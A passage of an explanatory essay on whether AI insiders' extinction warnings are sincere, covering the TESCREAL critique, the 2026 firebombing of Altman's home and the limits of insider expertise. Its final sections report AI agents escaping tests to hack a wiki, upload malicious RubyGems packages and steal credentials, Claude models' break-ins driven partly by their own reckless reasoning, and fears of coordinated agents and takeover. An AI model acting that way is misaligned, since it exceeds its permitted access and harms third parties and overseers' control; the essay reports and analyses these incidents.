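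Much of this history is accurate. Yudkowsky at first wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible and later came to fear it, and Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association in 1998. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a mid-1990s email to an Extropian mailing list in which he used a racist slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

But an argument's origins can't show that it is false. Wiener worried about machines that people couldn't stop in time long before most of these movements existed, and many people today come to the same fear without their influence. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine with no obvious interest in space settlement, tells readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution critics against assuming that safety researchers are all committed longtermists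 or that the field's founders had evil intentions.

The TESCREAL argument is better at explaining why frightened people build AI than why they are frightened. People have a reason to start an AI company if they think superintelligence is both inevitable and the way to paradise, but not if they only think it is dangerous. The argument also raises a fair question about who decides what humanity should risk for that paradise, which Coxon and many other insiders now ask too.

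### The attacks on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco house in the middle of the night. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he had written about existential risk from AI and was reportedly carrying a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people for shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to him.

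The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Critics can still argue that the group's message does harm. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and who cares only about the number of lives saved, may think that almost anything is justified.

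A few people in the movement have also used reckless language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words. Yudkowsky had written in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, though he was describing how states might enforce a treaty, not inviting readers to do it.

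Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better option than violence, and that decades of dire climate warnings have led to little violence against oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since few climate scientists say that everyone may be dead within ten years. Violence would also fail to stop the AI companies, which would carry on with more public sympathy and better security.

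Not everyone shared that sympathy in April. People on Reddit and Instagram celebrated the attack, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Most seemed angry at billionaires rather than afraid of superintelligence, so executives would still face some danger if nobody mentioned extinction again. An accurate warning can also provoke a violent person. The attack is a reason for campaigners to choose their words carefully and report threats, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

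### What would insincerity look like?

The fear is much older than the AI products it is said to promote, which suggests that it wasn't invented to sell them. Kaste (2025) returned for NPR to researchers the network had profiled in 2011, when they were already preparing for a machine that might get rid of people. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence months before he helped found OpenAI. But the age of the fear is little evidence that an engineer who joined a lab in 2024 and learned to worry there is sincere, because she acquired the job and the belief at about the same time.

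People who were pretending would also be unlikely to give up or risk money for it. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon left Anthropic before he received any shares. Big Technology notes that speaking out can help a whistleblower's career through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at advocacy groups, but few people would expect these rewards to be worth more than Anthropic shares in the autumn of 2026.

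The most telling comparison is between what people say in public and in private. If the concern were marketing, people would sound frightened in the press and relaxed in the office. Coxon reported the reverse, and Marks's remark about senior staff fits his account. Outsiders can't check what either man heard at work, but in a private email to Musk in 2015, Altman treated the arrival of powerful AI as a serious problem, much as he had in his blog post.

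Executives appear less sincere when their public statements are compared. In 2023 Altman told senators that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, with a different party in power, he told them that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the policy but not about the danger. Still, his audience seems to have influenced how much he said about the danger and what he wanted done about it.

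Some of the harshest critics accept that the fear is real. Bender and colleagues write that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes they are building a machine god". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball accuses the technology companies of exploiting the myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, but says these men now seem to believe it themselves. Sincerity best explains what many researchers have said and done, but it is probably only part of the explanation for executives, who have to please investors, officials and staff at once.

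### Sincere and possibly wrong

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade. He was sincere and well qualified, and there were terrible famines, but nothing on that scale happened. The physicist Leo Szilard was just as sincere when he worried in the 1930s about an atomic bomb, and he was right. Nobody could have told which of them was right from how frightened they were. Insincerity wouldn't prove a warning wrong either, since someone who sells smoke alarms may be right that a house is about to catch fire.

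Working at a frontier lab makes someone an expert on only part of the question. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* discusses a claim by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come. For example, someone who expects AI to kill everyone with an engineered virus is making a claim about epidemics as well as about AI, and an alignment researcher may know no more about epidemics than a layperson.

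Stuart Russell answered this in an AFP interview that appeared in Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*. He said a superintelligence might spread new pathogens or trick people into nuclear war, but that people probably can't list all its options, just as chimpanzees couldn't have explained how humans might wipe them out. The analogy is a good reason not to feel safe merely because we can't think of a method. But it would apply to any imagined superior being, so it can't show that such a machine is coming or that it would want to harm us.

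Insiders could help by being more specific. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, quoted by Fortune (2026), accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no examples of negligence that anyone could correct. He had a fair excuse, since he didn't want to reveal company secrets and was objecting to the whole race. But without examples, listeners have to rely on his judgement, and they can't tell how good it is just from knowing that he is honest.

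Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he calls Coxon's account of how people at two leading labs think "disconcerting (and plausible)." A reader can therefore accept Coxon's account of what his colleagues believe and still doubt their predictions about 2030.

### What the break-ins already justify

The security experts who spoke to Hall in September 2026 based their views on what had already happened. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said that the recent cases "have generally been security incidents". He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. But if the immediate danger is agents reaching systems they shouldn't, he thinks better security may be the more attainable place to start.

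Such work has plenty to prevent. By September, OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German wiki, and The Nation reported that they had attacked RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers across the software industry. The researchers who discovered that incident said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Independent researchers alleged more than two dozen other attacks, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

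These incidents alone justify closer supervision of tests, tighter control of what agents can reach, and prompt reports to the victims. Even someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero should want these measures, just as she would want a chemical plant to stop leaking into a river. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Trail of Bits and the security company HackerOne, signed a letter that OpenAI released in August calling for collective work on cyberdefence.

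Security may not be the whole problem. When Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models in July, it described them mainly as operational failures, because someone had left the tests connected to the internet. After finding a fourth, the company put more emphasis on alignment. It said the faulty tests had made the break-ins possible, but the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

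Nidhi Aggarwal, HackerOne's chief product officer, also works in security but is less sure its usual methods will be enough. Companies built their defences against human attackers, who have to sleep, and she worries about what 10,000 AI agents could do if they worked together. "At a certain point," she said, a motivated and smart enough collective "will figure out a way."
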